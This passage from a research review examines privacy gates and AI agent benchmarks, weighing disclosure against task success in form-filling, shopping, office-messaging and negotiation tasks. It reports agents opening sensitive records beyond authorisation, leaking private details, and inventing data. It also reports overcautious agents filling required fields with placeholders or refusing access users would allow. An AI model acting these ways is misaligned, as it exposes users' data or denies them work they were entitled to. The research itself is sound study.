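### A gate that asks who could be identified

Grötzner and Tippe, in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (2026), based their gate on a legal test. British guidance on anonymous data asks whether a competent and determined person with access to public records could work out who a text is about. The gate applies written definitions of personal data and trade secrets, then deals with each sensitive detail in a fixed order:

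1. Delete it if the request does not need it.
2. Otherwise replace it with a consistent invention, such as a different project name.
3. If that will not do, make it more general, so that the University of Oxford becomes "a leading UK university".
4. As a last resort, black it out.

The gate is designed to produce a text that, by the model's own estimate, could describe at least five people or organisations. The researchers compared it with Presidio, Microsoft's widely used tool for finding names, numbers and similar patterns. On 127 prompts, the gate neutralised all the explicit personal identifiers, while Presidio neutralised 52.6%. For trade secrets that a reader could infer only from context, the gate neutralised 89.9% and Presidio 3.1%.

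People then compared the answers to the original and protected prompts. They rated a loss as moderate if the answer became less precise, and as severe if it no longer served the request.

| Prompts | Gate: severe | Gate: moderate | Presidio: severe | Presidio: moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests (75) | 16.0% | 1.3% | 17.3% | 2.7% |
| Invented, dense with private details (25) | 28.0% | 36.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% |
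| Long and difficult cases (27) | 14.8% | 33.3% | 40.7% | 29.6% |
| All (127) | 18.1% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 20.5% |

The gate removed far more private information than Presidio and still did less damage overall. Blocking more text could not have achieved both. Presidio often hid words that were not private. In a question about whether Russians fled from the Mongols, it replaced the names of the peoples and made the question impossible to answer, while the gate left the question unchanged.

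The gate made similar mistakes elsewhere. One user asked about an activation error in a photo editor. The gate changed the program's name but kept the error code, which meant nothing without the name, and the remote model gave generic advice. Grötzner and Tippe treat this as evidence of a "semantic coupling limit", a point beyond which technical work can't have both strong privacy and high utility.

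The example does not establish such a limit. The name of a commercial program identifies hardly anyone, and a more selective gate could have passed it while hiding the licence key. The diagnosis in the insurance appeal supports the argument better, because the same fact is both sensitive and useful.

The study kept the threshold at five throughout, so it compares two gates but does not test the effect of strictness. Raising the threshold to ten or twenty could test whether a stricter gate meets its own threshold more often. The results would be hard to score because the model only estimates how many people a description fits, and even the human experts could not agree on the size of the group in one of the difficult cases.

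The gate also needs a strong model. Grötzner and Tippe found that three Gemma models small enough for a home computer were useless at spotting health information and similar facts that a reader has to infer, so they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a stand-in for a future local model. In practice, a gate running on Gemini would send every private detail to Google before removing it. With Gemini, the gate took 14 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 0.03 seconds for Presidio.

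## Simulations of agents at work

To return a purchase or arrange a trip, an agent opens records, fills in forms and writes messages. A privacy limit can fail or hinder the task at any of these steps. Researchers study this by giving agents realistic tasks for invented users, such as filling in a web form, writing to a colleague or negotiating a bill. They label in advance which details each task needs, then record what the agent achieved and what it disclosed.

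Most of these benchmarks report task success and disclosure separately. Some also report the share of runs that succeed without an improper disclosure. This combined measure does not distinguish a run that leaked from one that only failed.

### A form that asks for a missing fact

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates four errands: a job application, a return to an online shop, a travel booking, and a medical intake form with an insurance pre-authorisation. The user gives the agent a short summary that covers the form except for one item, such as an order number. The missing item is in more sensitive records, such as the full order history, which the agent can open but the user did not offer. The form also has optional fields with friendly suggestions, such as that a saved household contact may help with follow-up. Private details in these fields count as unauthorised disclosure.

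The researchers tested 64 combinations of errand, browsing program and language model, with ten runs each. The last column of the table is the difference between the other two.

| What the agent received | Task success | Success without unauthorised disclosure | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete summary | 59.1% | 31.1% | 28.0% |
| Incomplete summary | 41.1% | 10.3% | 30.8% |
| Incomplete summary, soft guidance | 38.3% | 20.8% | 17.5% |
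| Incomplete summary, explicit restriction | 29.8% | 23.3% | 6.5% |

Leaving one needed fact out of the summary lowered task success by 18 percentage points. It also raised the share of successful runs with an unauthorised disclosure from 47% to 75%. Because many more runs failed, the share of all runs that succeeded but included an unauthorised disclosure rose only from 28.0% to 30.8%.

The effect of an incomplete summary depended on the errand. In the shop return, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed nothing unauthorised with the complete summary, but with the incomplete one it scored 58.1 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines the breadth and sensitivity of the disclosures. In the medical errand, GPT-5.4 opened 16.7% of the sensitive sources with the complete summary and 58.3% with the incomplete one. In the job application, however, three models invented an email address in every run, so they failed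 the task but disclosed nothing. In the travel booking, several models disclosed more with the complete summary, because they followed the form's suggestions and added other people's contact details and payment information. With a fact missing, they filled in only the essential fields.

Withholding a needed fact therefore sometimes causes disclosure elsewhere. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the type of fact matters, because a model can make up a plausible email address more easily than an insurance number.

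### Soft guidance and an explicit restriction

The soft guidance told the agent that the summary should normally be enough and that it could leave a missing field blank. The explicit restriction forbade the agent to use other records and listed the only fields it could submit.

The paper gives two baselines for task success with the incomplete summary, 41.1% and 52.8%, and does not explain the difference. The 41.1% is the average over all 64 combinations and corresponds to the 10.3% rate of clean successes. From that baseline, soft guidance lowered task success by 2.8 points and the restriction lowered it by 11.3. The losses would be 14.5 and 23.0 points if measured from 52.8%. The higher figure may leave out Agent-E, the browsing program that completed the fewest tasks, since the other two averaged about 52.5%.

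On the lower starting point, soft guidance reduced successes with a disclosure by 13.3 points and raised clean successes by 10.5, so most of the change was a real improvement. Moving from soft guidance to the restriction reduced successes with a disclosure by another 11.0 points, but it raised clean successes by only 2.5 points and failures by 8.5. The threshold model also predicts that, as a gate gets stricter, more task success is lost for each disclosure prevented.

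The paper's introduction reports that disclosure persists in 77% of completed tasks under the restriction, but the averages in the table imply about 22%. The 77% matches the share of all runs that did not both complete the task and avoid disclosure, and in most of those runs the task was not completed.

Some agents may have failed the task because they obeyed the restriction. The study defines the missing item as a required field that appears only in records outside the summary, and the restriction told agents to leave such fields blank. An agent that did so would fail, while an agent that opened a forbidden record, copied the missing item and submitted nothing else would count as a clean success. In the medical errand, agents kept opening sensitive records under both instructions. Those under the restriction submitted no unauthorised details from the records, so they obeyed the limit on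 sending but not the limit on reading. The experiment varies strictness and shows less disclosure by a fixed standard under the stricter rule, but it does not show better compliance with that rule.

The effect on task success also varied between errands. In the shop return, the restriction raised clean successes from 21.7% to 56.7% with one of the browsing programs, because it kept agents away from pages they did not need. In the travel booking, either instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 so cautious that they wrote placeholders such as "N/A" in required fields and never succeeded.

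Cheong and colleagues also tested a gate that acts just before the agent submits the form. A separate model, GPT-5.5, clears any optional field containing information that is not in the user's summary. This lowered the average disclosure score from 32.4 to 1.2 and left task success at 65.0% in this smaller test. The gate could not have lowered task success, because it never changes required fields and success depends only on those. A few leaks remained because GPT-5.4 had put private details, such as an employer's name, into required fields.

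### Removing only what the task does not need

Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, reached an apparently opposite result. They sent shopping agents to Amazon and eBay with 180 tasks, each from an invented user who mixed useful details with irrelevant ones. For example, a user who needs glucose test strips might also mention a divorce. The agents could disclose the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking a product filter that implied it. With GPT-4o and a program called Browser-Use on Amazon, the researchers counted 905 direct disclosures through clicks and similar actions and 182 through typed text. A gate that checks only the text an agent writes would miss most of these disclosures.

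The researchers then had a model remove every irrelevant detail before the agent started, and they checked the result by hand. The table shows the change in task success for Browser-Use, which improved more than the other program they tested.

| Website | Form of the request | Success after removal | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Chat | 100.0% | +17.9 |
| Amazon | Email | 100.0% | +7.1 |
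| Amazon | Direct request | 100.0% | +10.7 |
| eBay | Chat | 100.0% | +6.7 |
| eBay | Email | 100.0% | +6.7 |
| eBay | Direct request | 96.7% | −3.3 |

The often-quoted gain of 17.9% is the best of these results and probably reflects five more successes in 28 tasks. The average gain in the table is about 8 points. Roh and colleagues also report an overall rise from 73.4% to 99.4%, but the results by website imply a starting point of about 92%. The average gain for AutoGen, the other program, was just over one point. In Browser-Use, the agent's own model decides whether it has succeeded, so a shorter request may also have made the agent more confident without improving its purchases.

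Telling the agent to be careful not to use irrelevant information worked much worse than removing that information. In a test with 13 invented users, the oversharing rate rose from 58.9% to 86.0% when the instruction was added. The researchers suggest that the instruction drew the model's attention to the irrelevant details and led to longer sessions with more chances to disclose them. If the figure is the study's usual rate, disclosures divided by actions, longer sessions alone cannot explain the rise. The test covered one model, one website and one wording, so it shows that a privacy instruction can increase oversharing but not how often it does.

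The browser company Brave hosted the project as part of its internship programme. Its *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* describes privacy and utility as allies. That is fair for details a task does not need, as earlier experiments on single prompts also found, but it does not follow for details a task may need, such as an order number or a diagnosis.

The two studies are compatible because they withheld different kinds of information. Roh and colleagues removed irrelevant details and kept everything the purchase required, so their agents had fewer distractions and no missing facts to look for. Cheong and colleagues removed a required fact but let the agents find it in a more sensitive place. When the summary was complete, their results agreed with those of the shopping study. In the job application, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had disclosed unauthorised details when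 they worked from the full set of files. With a complete summary, both finished every application and disclosed almost nothing, even though they could still open the other files.

An operator who gives an agent less data should therefore check that the remaining data is enough for the task and block access to the records where the agent might look for more. The shopping study had labels marking every detail as relevant or irrelevant, but a gate in ordinary use has no such labels.

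### Office messages and requests to be thorough

*CI-Work* simulates 125 office tasks. In each, an agent searches an employee's email, chats and other records, then writes to a colleague, a manager or an outsider. The search can return four items that the message needs and four that it should leave out. For instance, a request for more computing power should include the usage figures but not mention that staff play video games while the machines are down.

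A case counts as a violation if the message discloses any sensitive item. Among nine models, the violation rate ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. However, DeepSeek-R1 conveyed only 53.1% of the needed items, compared with 95.0% for Grok-3.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 two privacy instructions. The first was a general request to withhold sensitive information. The second made the model consider the sender, the recipient and the suitability of each item before it acted.

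| Instruction | Sensitive items disclosed | Cases with a violation | Needed items conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| General | 9.0% | 21.3% | 81.0% |
| Item by item | 9.0% | 22.1% | 84.9% |

Both instructions reduced disclosure, but they also lost many needed items. Each case has equal numbers of needed and sensitive items, so the general instruction lost about five needed items for every sensitive item it protected, and the more detailed one lost between three and four. On the threshold model's measure of sensitivity, GPT-5's score fell from about 2.7 to 2.2 with the general instruction and 2.4 with the detailed one. GPT-5 became more cautious and also somewhat worse at separating the two kinds of item, though some needed items may be missing because the agent never found them.

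A privacy instruction can also lower an agent's utility without reducing privacy violations. In *PrivacyFlow* (2026), one lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's average utility from 0.846 to 0.759 and left the share of steps without a privacy violation at about 88%. A procedure that made the agent reason explicitly about its information flows raised that share to 96.6% at about the same utility. Withholding private details was not the main reason this procedure lowered utility. Across six agents, 201 of the 240 new failures occurred at steps where the agent had not violated privacy either with or without the procedure.

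In *CI-Work*, GPT-5 disclosed more sensitive items when the user called the task important and asked for a thorough, concrete message. The violation rate nearly doubled when the user also pointed to specific sources without first checking them for private material. In both cases, the messages conveyed fewer of the needed items. In the *Loose Lips* conversations, by contrast, an instruction to share everything necessary increased both completeness and leakage.

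GPT-5 disclosed a smaller share of the sensitive items as the number of items of each kind rose from one to twelve, but more of the cases contained at least one disclosure. A benchmark that counts violations per task will therefore make an agent look worse as its tasks get larger, even if it handles each item slightly better.

### Negotiations in which private facts matter

In the office cases, a perfect agent could convey every needed item and withhold every sensitive one. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) makes this harder with 200 negotiations among three to seven agents whose private facts affect which agreement would work. In one, the head of a power company wants a slow timetable because a network hub is overloaded and needs a $200 million repair, which the company has not made public. The researchers checked that each problem could be solved if all the agents knew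 everything, but they did not check whether it could be solved without revealing private facts.

Giving each agent an explicit list of what it must not disclose reduced leakage in the negotiations for all five models, compared with runs without the list.

| Model | Private facts leaked without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
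| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate when told explicitly not to disclose, but that figure is its rate without the list. Most of the leaks were hints or partial disclosures, which the judge, also GPT-5, had to infer.

Agreements were rare under both conditions. GPT-4's agents reached agreement in 13.5% of negotiations without the list and 9.2% with it, and Gemini's agents did so in 7.9% and 6.6%. These percentages fit about 75 negotiations per condition better than 200. If so, GPT-4's agents reached three fewer agreements with the list, and Gemini's one fewer. The list may have made agreement harder, but the evidence is very weak.

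In other negotiations, privacy directly helps the user. A seller who reveals the lowest price they would accept will probably get only that price. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a benchmark for this problem with 1,764 scenarios such as refunds, rents and medical bills. The other party follows a fixed program that exploits any disclosed limit. A simple rule-based agent that kept its user's limit secret obtained 0.70 of the achievable gain on average. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the gain fell to zero. This is a worst case, because today's language models often fail to exploit such information when they play the other party.

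Liu scores "faithful success", which requires the agent to reach the right outcome while respecting the user's limit, asking before exceeding its authority, and keeping the user's confidences. He tested three safeguards on one small model, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Safeguard | Deals | Confidentiality breaches | Faithful success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 54% | 30% |
| Checklist of duties before each action | 55% | 49% | 30% |
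| Strict loyalty instructions | 26% | 35% | 23% |
| Program that blocks unauthorised commitments | 54% | 57% | 33% |

The strict instructions told the agent to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger, to hide even the existence of private information and to say less when in doubt. They cut confidentiality breaches by about a third, deals by more than half and faithful success by 7 points. The 7-point drop slightly understates the loss, because the right outcome in a tenth of the scenarios is to walk away, and an agent that rarely makes deals will often do that anyway. The blocking program left confidentiality roughly unchanged, which is expected because it does not read the agent's messages.

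The same benchmark contains a rare case of a limit that tightens while the agent works. In 30% of the situations, the user changes the worst acceptable price during the negotiation, for example by lowering the most they will pay. Of the agreements that followed such a change, 15% broke the new limit, including 13% that the old limit would have allowed. Under the theory set out earlier, compliance gets worse mainly through agreements of this second kind. However, this limit applied to price, not data, and replacing an instruction in the middle of a conversation is harder for an agent than starting with the strict version.

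### Comparing one model with another

The claim that more useful agents leak more rests largely on comparisons between models working under the same rule. These comparisons cannot show how a stricter rule would affect any one model.

In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang and colleagues tested ten agents and found a rank correlation of 0.82 between the share of tasks an agent completed and the share in which it collected unnecessary private data. A weak agent that gives up early opens few records, which would produce such a correlation even if privacy and usefulness never conflicted. One exception was GPT-5.1, which had the second-highest completion rate but, under later questioning, disclosed protected facts 32 points less often than Claude Sonnet 4, which completed a similar share of tasks.

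*CI-Work* found a weaker correlation, about 0.4, between the needed items that agents conveyed and the sensitive ones they disclosed. A correlation of that size would not be statistically significant across nine models, but this one is, so the researchers probably calculated it across the 45 combinations of model and recipient type. Among the three sizes of GPT-4.1 they compared, the larger versions conveyed more needed items and leaked more. The researchers suggest that small models sometimes protect a secret only because they overlook it in a long document.

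Juneja and colleagues also report that task completion generally rose with leakage in their negotiations, but GPT-5 had the highest completion scores and the lowest leakage. With only five models, this exception seriously weakens the evidence for the trend.

Leak rates are easier to compare among recent agents because nearly all of them can do the tasks. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used their *AgentCIScope* benchmark to test 12 combinations of model and agent program on 936 office and personal errands. Task success ranged from 93.8% to 99.3%, but the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. These leak rates are higher than in ordinary use because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked.

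The program around the model also affected leakage. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw, 11 percentage points more than in Claude Code, with almost the same task success. At least some of the leakage in these agents can therefore be avoided with little or no loss of usefulness.

Guo and colleagues also ran every task five times. For Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose from 32.5% after one run to 46.0% after five. If every task had carried the same risk of a leak, independent from run to run, the share would have reached about 86%, so the leaks were concentrated in particular tasks. An operator could look for those tasks before deployment and restrict them more tightly, although a single trial run of each task would miss some.

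## Studies of users and of services in use

In most experiments so far, researchers or language models labelled the private details in advance, and simulated users accepted whatever the gate did. Real people disagree about what is private, and they can overrule a tool or stop using it. Their privacy also depends on every company that handles a prompt after it leaves their machine.

### A model that decides for a particular person

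Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tested whether a language model could grant or refuse phone permissions on a person's behalf. The recipients were apps rather than a remote model, but a gate makes the same kind of decision. The 307 participants, from Britain and the United States, each wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences. They then made a total of 14,682 decisions about whether well-known Android apps should have access to their location, contacts, microphone and similar data.

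Six models given no information about the individual matched the majority's choice on 75% to 86% of the requests. Matching individuals was harder because people often disagreed. The researchers tested two of the models against individual decisions, before and after adding each person's statement to the prompt.

| Model | Same decision as the user | Looser than the user | Stricter than the user |
|---|---|---|---|
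| GPT-4o | 66.5% → 70.4% | 16.4% → 10.4% | 17.2% → 19.2% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 67.4% → 69.9% | 10.1% → 6.4% | 22.5% → 23.7% |

The statements made both models more cautious and also improved GPT-4o's judgment. Given that participants refused about 56% of the requests, GPT-4o's score on the threshold model's sensitivity measure was roughly 0.8 without the statements and 1.1 with them. The extra caution was most visible in scenarios that were a matter of taste, where the share of decisions stricter than the user's rose from 5.9% to 15.9%.

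Individual results differed widely from the averages, with agreement rising by as much as 55 percentage points for one participant and falling by 33 for another. Groschupp and colleagues found that some participants with the largest drops had made statements that contradicted their choices, such as permissive statements from people who refused most requests. When GPT-4o was also given up to eight examples of a person's actual decisions, overall agreement fell by about one point. Decisions looser than the user's became 5 to 7 points less common, and stricter ones became 7 to 8 points more common.

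The researchers also tried a much stricter setting. GPT-4o could grant access only if it was 100% confident but could refuse at 50% confidence, and it left all other requests to the user. It decided 64.3% of the requests and never granted anything the user would have refused, but in 30% of its decisions, it refused something the user would have allowed. These figures are almost exactly what GPT-4o's refusals alone would produce, so it apparently avoided wrong approvals by granting nothing and leaving every approval to the user.

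Some users may accept a strict decision if they see the reason for it. Participants reviewed 611 cases in which GPT-4o had disagreed with them. They sided with the model about 60% of the time when it had refused access they had allowed, but only 27% of the time when it had allowed access they had refused. The explanations may have been persuasive without being right, and refusals had no practical consequences for participants because no app stopped working. Participants' choices in the study also differed somewhat from their behaviour, as they chose to allow 77% of the 472 permissions they had granted on their own phones.

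### One setting for everyone

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CIDER*, measured how much people's privacy limits differ. They asked 169 people about situations such as a coach telling a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. For each situation, participants saw nine versions of the message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identification, from anonymous to fully named. Participants marked each version as comfortable or not, from the viewpoint of the sender, the recipient or the person the message was about.

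Participants accepted 49.9% of the messages. Acceptance ranged from 73.8% for the vague, anonymous version to 29.2% for the detailed version that named the person. Two people with the same role in the same situation agreed on 59% of the versions on average. Random answers at each version's average acceptance rate would have agreed on about 54%, so sharing a situation and a role made people's answers only slightly more alike. The same person's answers in two different situations agreed on 64%.

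The acceptance rates make it possible to calculate how often a single rule would overrule people, if all nine versions were equally common.

| Messages the rule allows | Blocked, though the person accepted them | Allowed, though the person rejected them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 0% |
| Only the vague, anonymous version | 41.7% | 2.9% |
| All anonymous versions | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| All except those that fully identify the person | 11.0% | 27.8% |
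| All | 0% | 50.1% |

Even the best fixed choice among the nine versions would go against people's answers about 38% of the time. An operator might still choose a strict rule, because an unwanted disclosure usually does more harm than a blocked message, but should expect many users to find it too strict.

The situations came from PrivacyLens, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used to test PrivacyChecker, and all of them involve sharing that its designers consider a breach of privacy norms. Counting every such disclosure as a leak would therefore contradict these participants' judgments about half the time. This does not make the benchmark wrong, because 64 of the 169 participants answered as recipients, and a recipient's comfort with hearing a secret does not give anyone permission to share it.

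A gate could instead learn each person's limits. Without any history, GPT-5.4 predicted 61.9% of a person's answers correctly, about as many as the best fixed rule. With the person's answers to six earlier situations, it predicted 72.5% correctly. Models small enough to run on a user's own machine improved less. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 54.3% to 57.8%. History also made some small models predict refusal much more often for the most revealing messages. With history, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly predicted that a person would accept the detailed, fully identified version in 3% of the cases where they had refused it, down from 27%, but wrongly predicted a refusal in 80% of the cases where they had accepted it, up from 56%.

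The models that best understand a person's limits are usually remote, and sending them the person's history of private decisions is itself a disclosure.

### A released gate: OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Privacy Filter, which OpenAI (2026) released in April, is a gate that avoids this problem by using fixed categories. The model is free to download and runs in a web browser or on a laptop. It labels eight categories of text: names of private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates linked to a person, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Another program then masks or replaces the labelled text.

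OpenAI reports the filter's precision (the share of flagged tokens that are private) and recall (the share of private tokens that it flags).

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents in six languages | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| The same, after OpenAI corrected the test's labels | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| Passwords and keys in program code | 74.7% | 96.5% |
| Legal and medical questions | 41.4% | 79.5% |
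| The same, after training on a tenth of that test's training data | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Short texts with a clue before the private item | 95.1% | 86.3% |
| Short texts with only the private item | 81.6% | 58.4% |

Even at the reported recall of 98%, about 18% of documents with ten private details would leak at least one, if the filter's misses were independent. The filter does much worse on unfamiliar text, though its precision on legal and medical questions is low partly because that test counted only the questioner's own details as private, while the filter also flags other people's.

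Users can make Privacy Filter stricter without retraining it. The model estimates how likely each token is to belong to each category, and a decoding program then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text. Users can adjust that program's settings so that it starts and extends redactions more readily, which raises recall and lowers precision. This is close to moving the threshold in the theoretical model. OpenAI publishes only one pair of scores for each test, so the figures do not show how fast precision falls as the filter gets stricter. They also do not measure the quality of answers to filtered prompts.

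The filter can also be made stricter by changing what it counts as private, but this requires further training. In the insurance appeal, it should catch the patient's name, address and policy number, but none of its eight categories covers a diagnosis or a salary. The filter would probably do little harm to the letter, since a local program can restore the masked details, but it would leave the diagnosis, the patient's most sensitive detail, exposed.

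A mask can still remove something a task needs. In the announcement, OpenAI shows an email in which the filter hides a product's launch date, though the date isn't about a private person. A model asked to plan the launch from the filtered email would not know the date.

OpenAI warns against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity or legal compliance. The filter can miss unusual names and new password formats, and it can hide public places or harmless strings of characters. For medical, legal, financial and similar work, OpenAI recommends testing the filter on the organisation's own text and keeping human reviewers.

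### What a promise not to keep data is worth

Many customers rely on zero data retention instead of a filter. Under this setting, the provider promises not to store a prompt after answering it. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports a test of such promises by the security company Dragos. His team put bait into about two million prompts and found that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen and retention settings had been ignored.

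The fake secrets used as bait included passwords, unique web links and access keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service. Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that the team sent each item only once, to one provider, and controlled the systems where anyone might try to use it. Any later use therefore showed where the item had leaked.

*Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model. A customer may send a request to a router, a service that passes it to one of many companies offering the same model. That company may pass it on again, and every company along the way can read the whole prompt. One router was sending requests to a marketplace it had not disclosed, and several hundred routes ran through a system the researchers could not identify. Thieves tried a couple of hundred of the Amazon keys, some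 within hours. None of the three breached providers knew about the intrusion until Dragos told them.

One AI developer opened links from roughly two thirds of the prompts marked for zero retention. A program might check links while it prepares the answer, so opening a link does not prove that a company stored the prompt. But McDaniel also reports that automated visitors returned to links two or three days after a request, so someone had kept at least the link. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells a tool for blocking secrets before they reach a model, and so has an interest in concluding that customers need one.

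OpenRouter, a large router, responded by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 of the connections it offers (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Dragos*). OpenRouter said its own systems had not been breached.

The counts of stolen bait are minimums, because a thief can copy a prompt without using anything in it. They also don't measure an ordinary user's risk, because they depend on which routes the team tested, and a request sent directly to a model's developer passes through fewer intermediaries. Stolen keys are also easier to detect than stolen medical facts, because a thief can misuse a diagnosis without logging in anywhere.

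The study does show how a company's promise to protect data differs from a check that stops data from leaving the user's machine. A retention setting works only if every company that handles the prompt honours it, and it doesn't stop an intruder from copying prompts as they arrive, even if the provider is honest. A password that never leaves the machine cannot leak from any of these companies. If the model has to read a detail, such as the diagnosis in the appeal, the patient can only choose a more trustworthy route or accept a weaker letter.

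### When users go around the limit

A gate on an approved tool protects only what people send through that tool. Employees who find that a filter ruins their answers might paste the full text into a chatbot on a personal account. Suppose a company's loose filter lets through 10% of private details and its strict filter lets through 2%. If a share x of requests moves to an unfiltered chatbot after the company tightens the filter, total exposure is

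0.02 × (1 − x) + x.

This reaches the original 10% when x is about 8%, or one request in twelve. If more requests than that move, the strict filter leaves the company's data more exposed than the loose one did, even though the approved tool's logs still show an 80% improvement.

None of the studies described so far measured how often this happens, and none was a field trial that varied how strict a limit was for people doing their own work.

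A survey could find that staff under strict limits use more unapproved tools, but it could not show that the limits caused this. A company may have tightened its rules because staff were already using such tools. Companies with strict rules, such as banks and law firms, may also employ people with more reason to use AI. Finally, stricter rules make more tools count as unapproved. If 40 of 100 employees use an outside chatbot and the company then bans it, the number using unapproved tools rises from 0 to 40 without anyone changing their behaviour. Violation rates are hard to compare for the same reason when a rule tightens.

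Asking employees for their reasons does not solve the problem, because people who have broken a rule may hide it or blame the rule when they preferred another product. Groschupp and colleagues found contradictions between what participants said and what they chose, which is another reason for caution, even though those participants had broken no rules.

A company could get better evidence by randomly assigning teams to a strict or a loose filter and comparing them over several months. It would need to record completed work, blocked requests and visits to outside chatbots, and to use the same fixed list of what counts as a disclosure for both groups. Random assignment would make the groups similar on average in their need for AI and their attitude to rules, so a lasting difference in outside use would be good evidence that strictness caused it. Network logs would not show an employee photographing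 the screen with a personal phone, so the trial would probably still underestimate workarounds.
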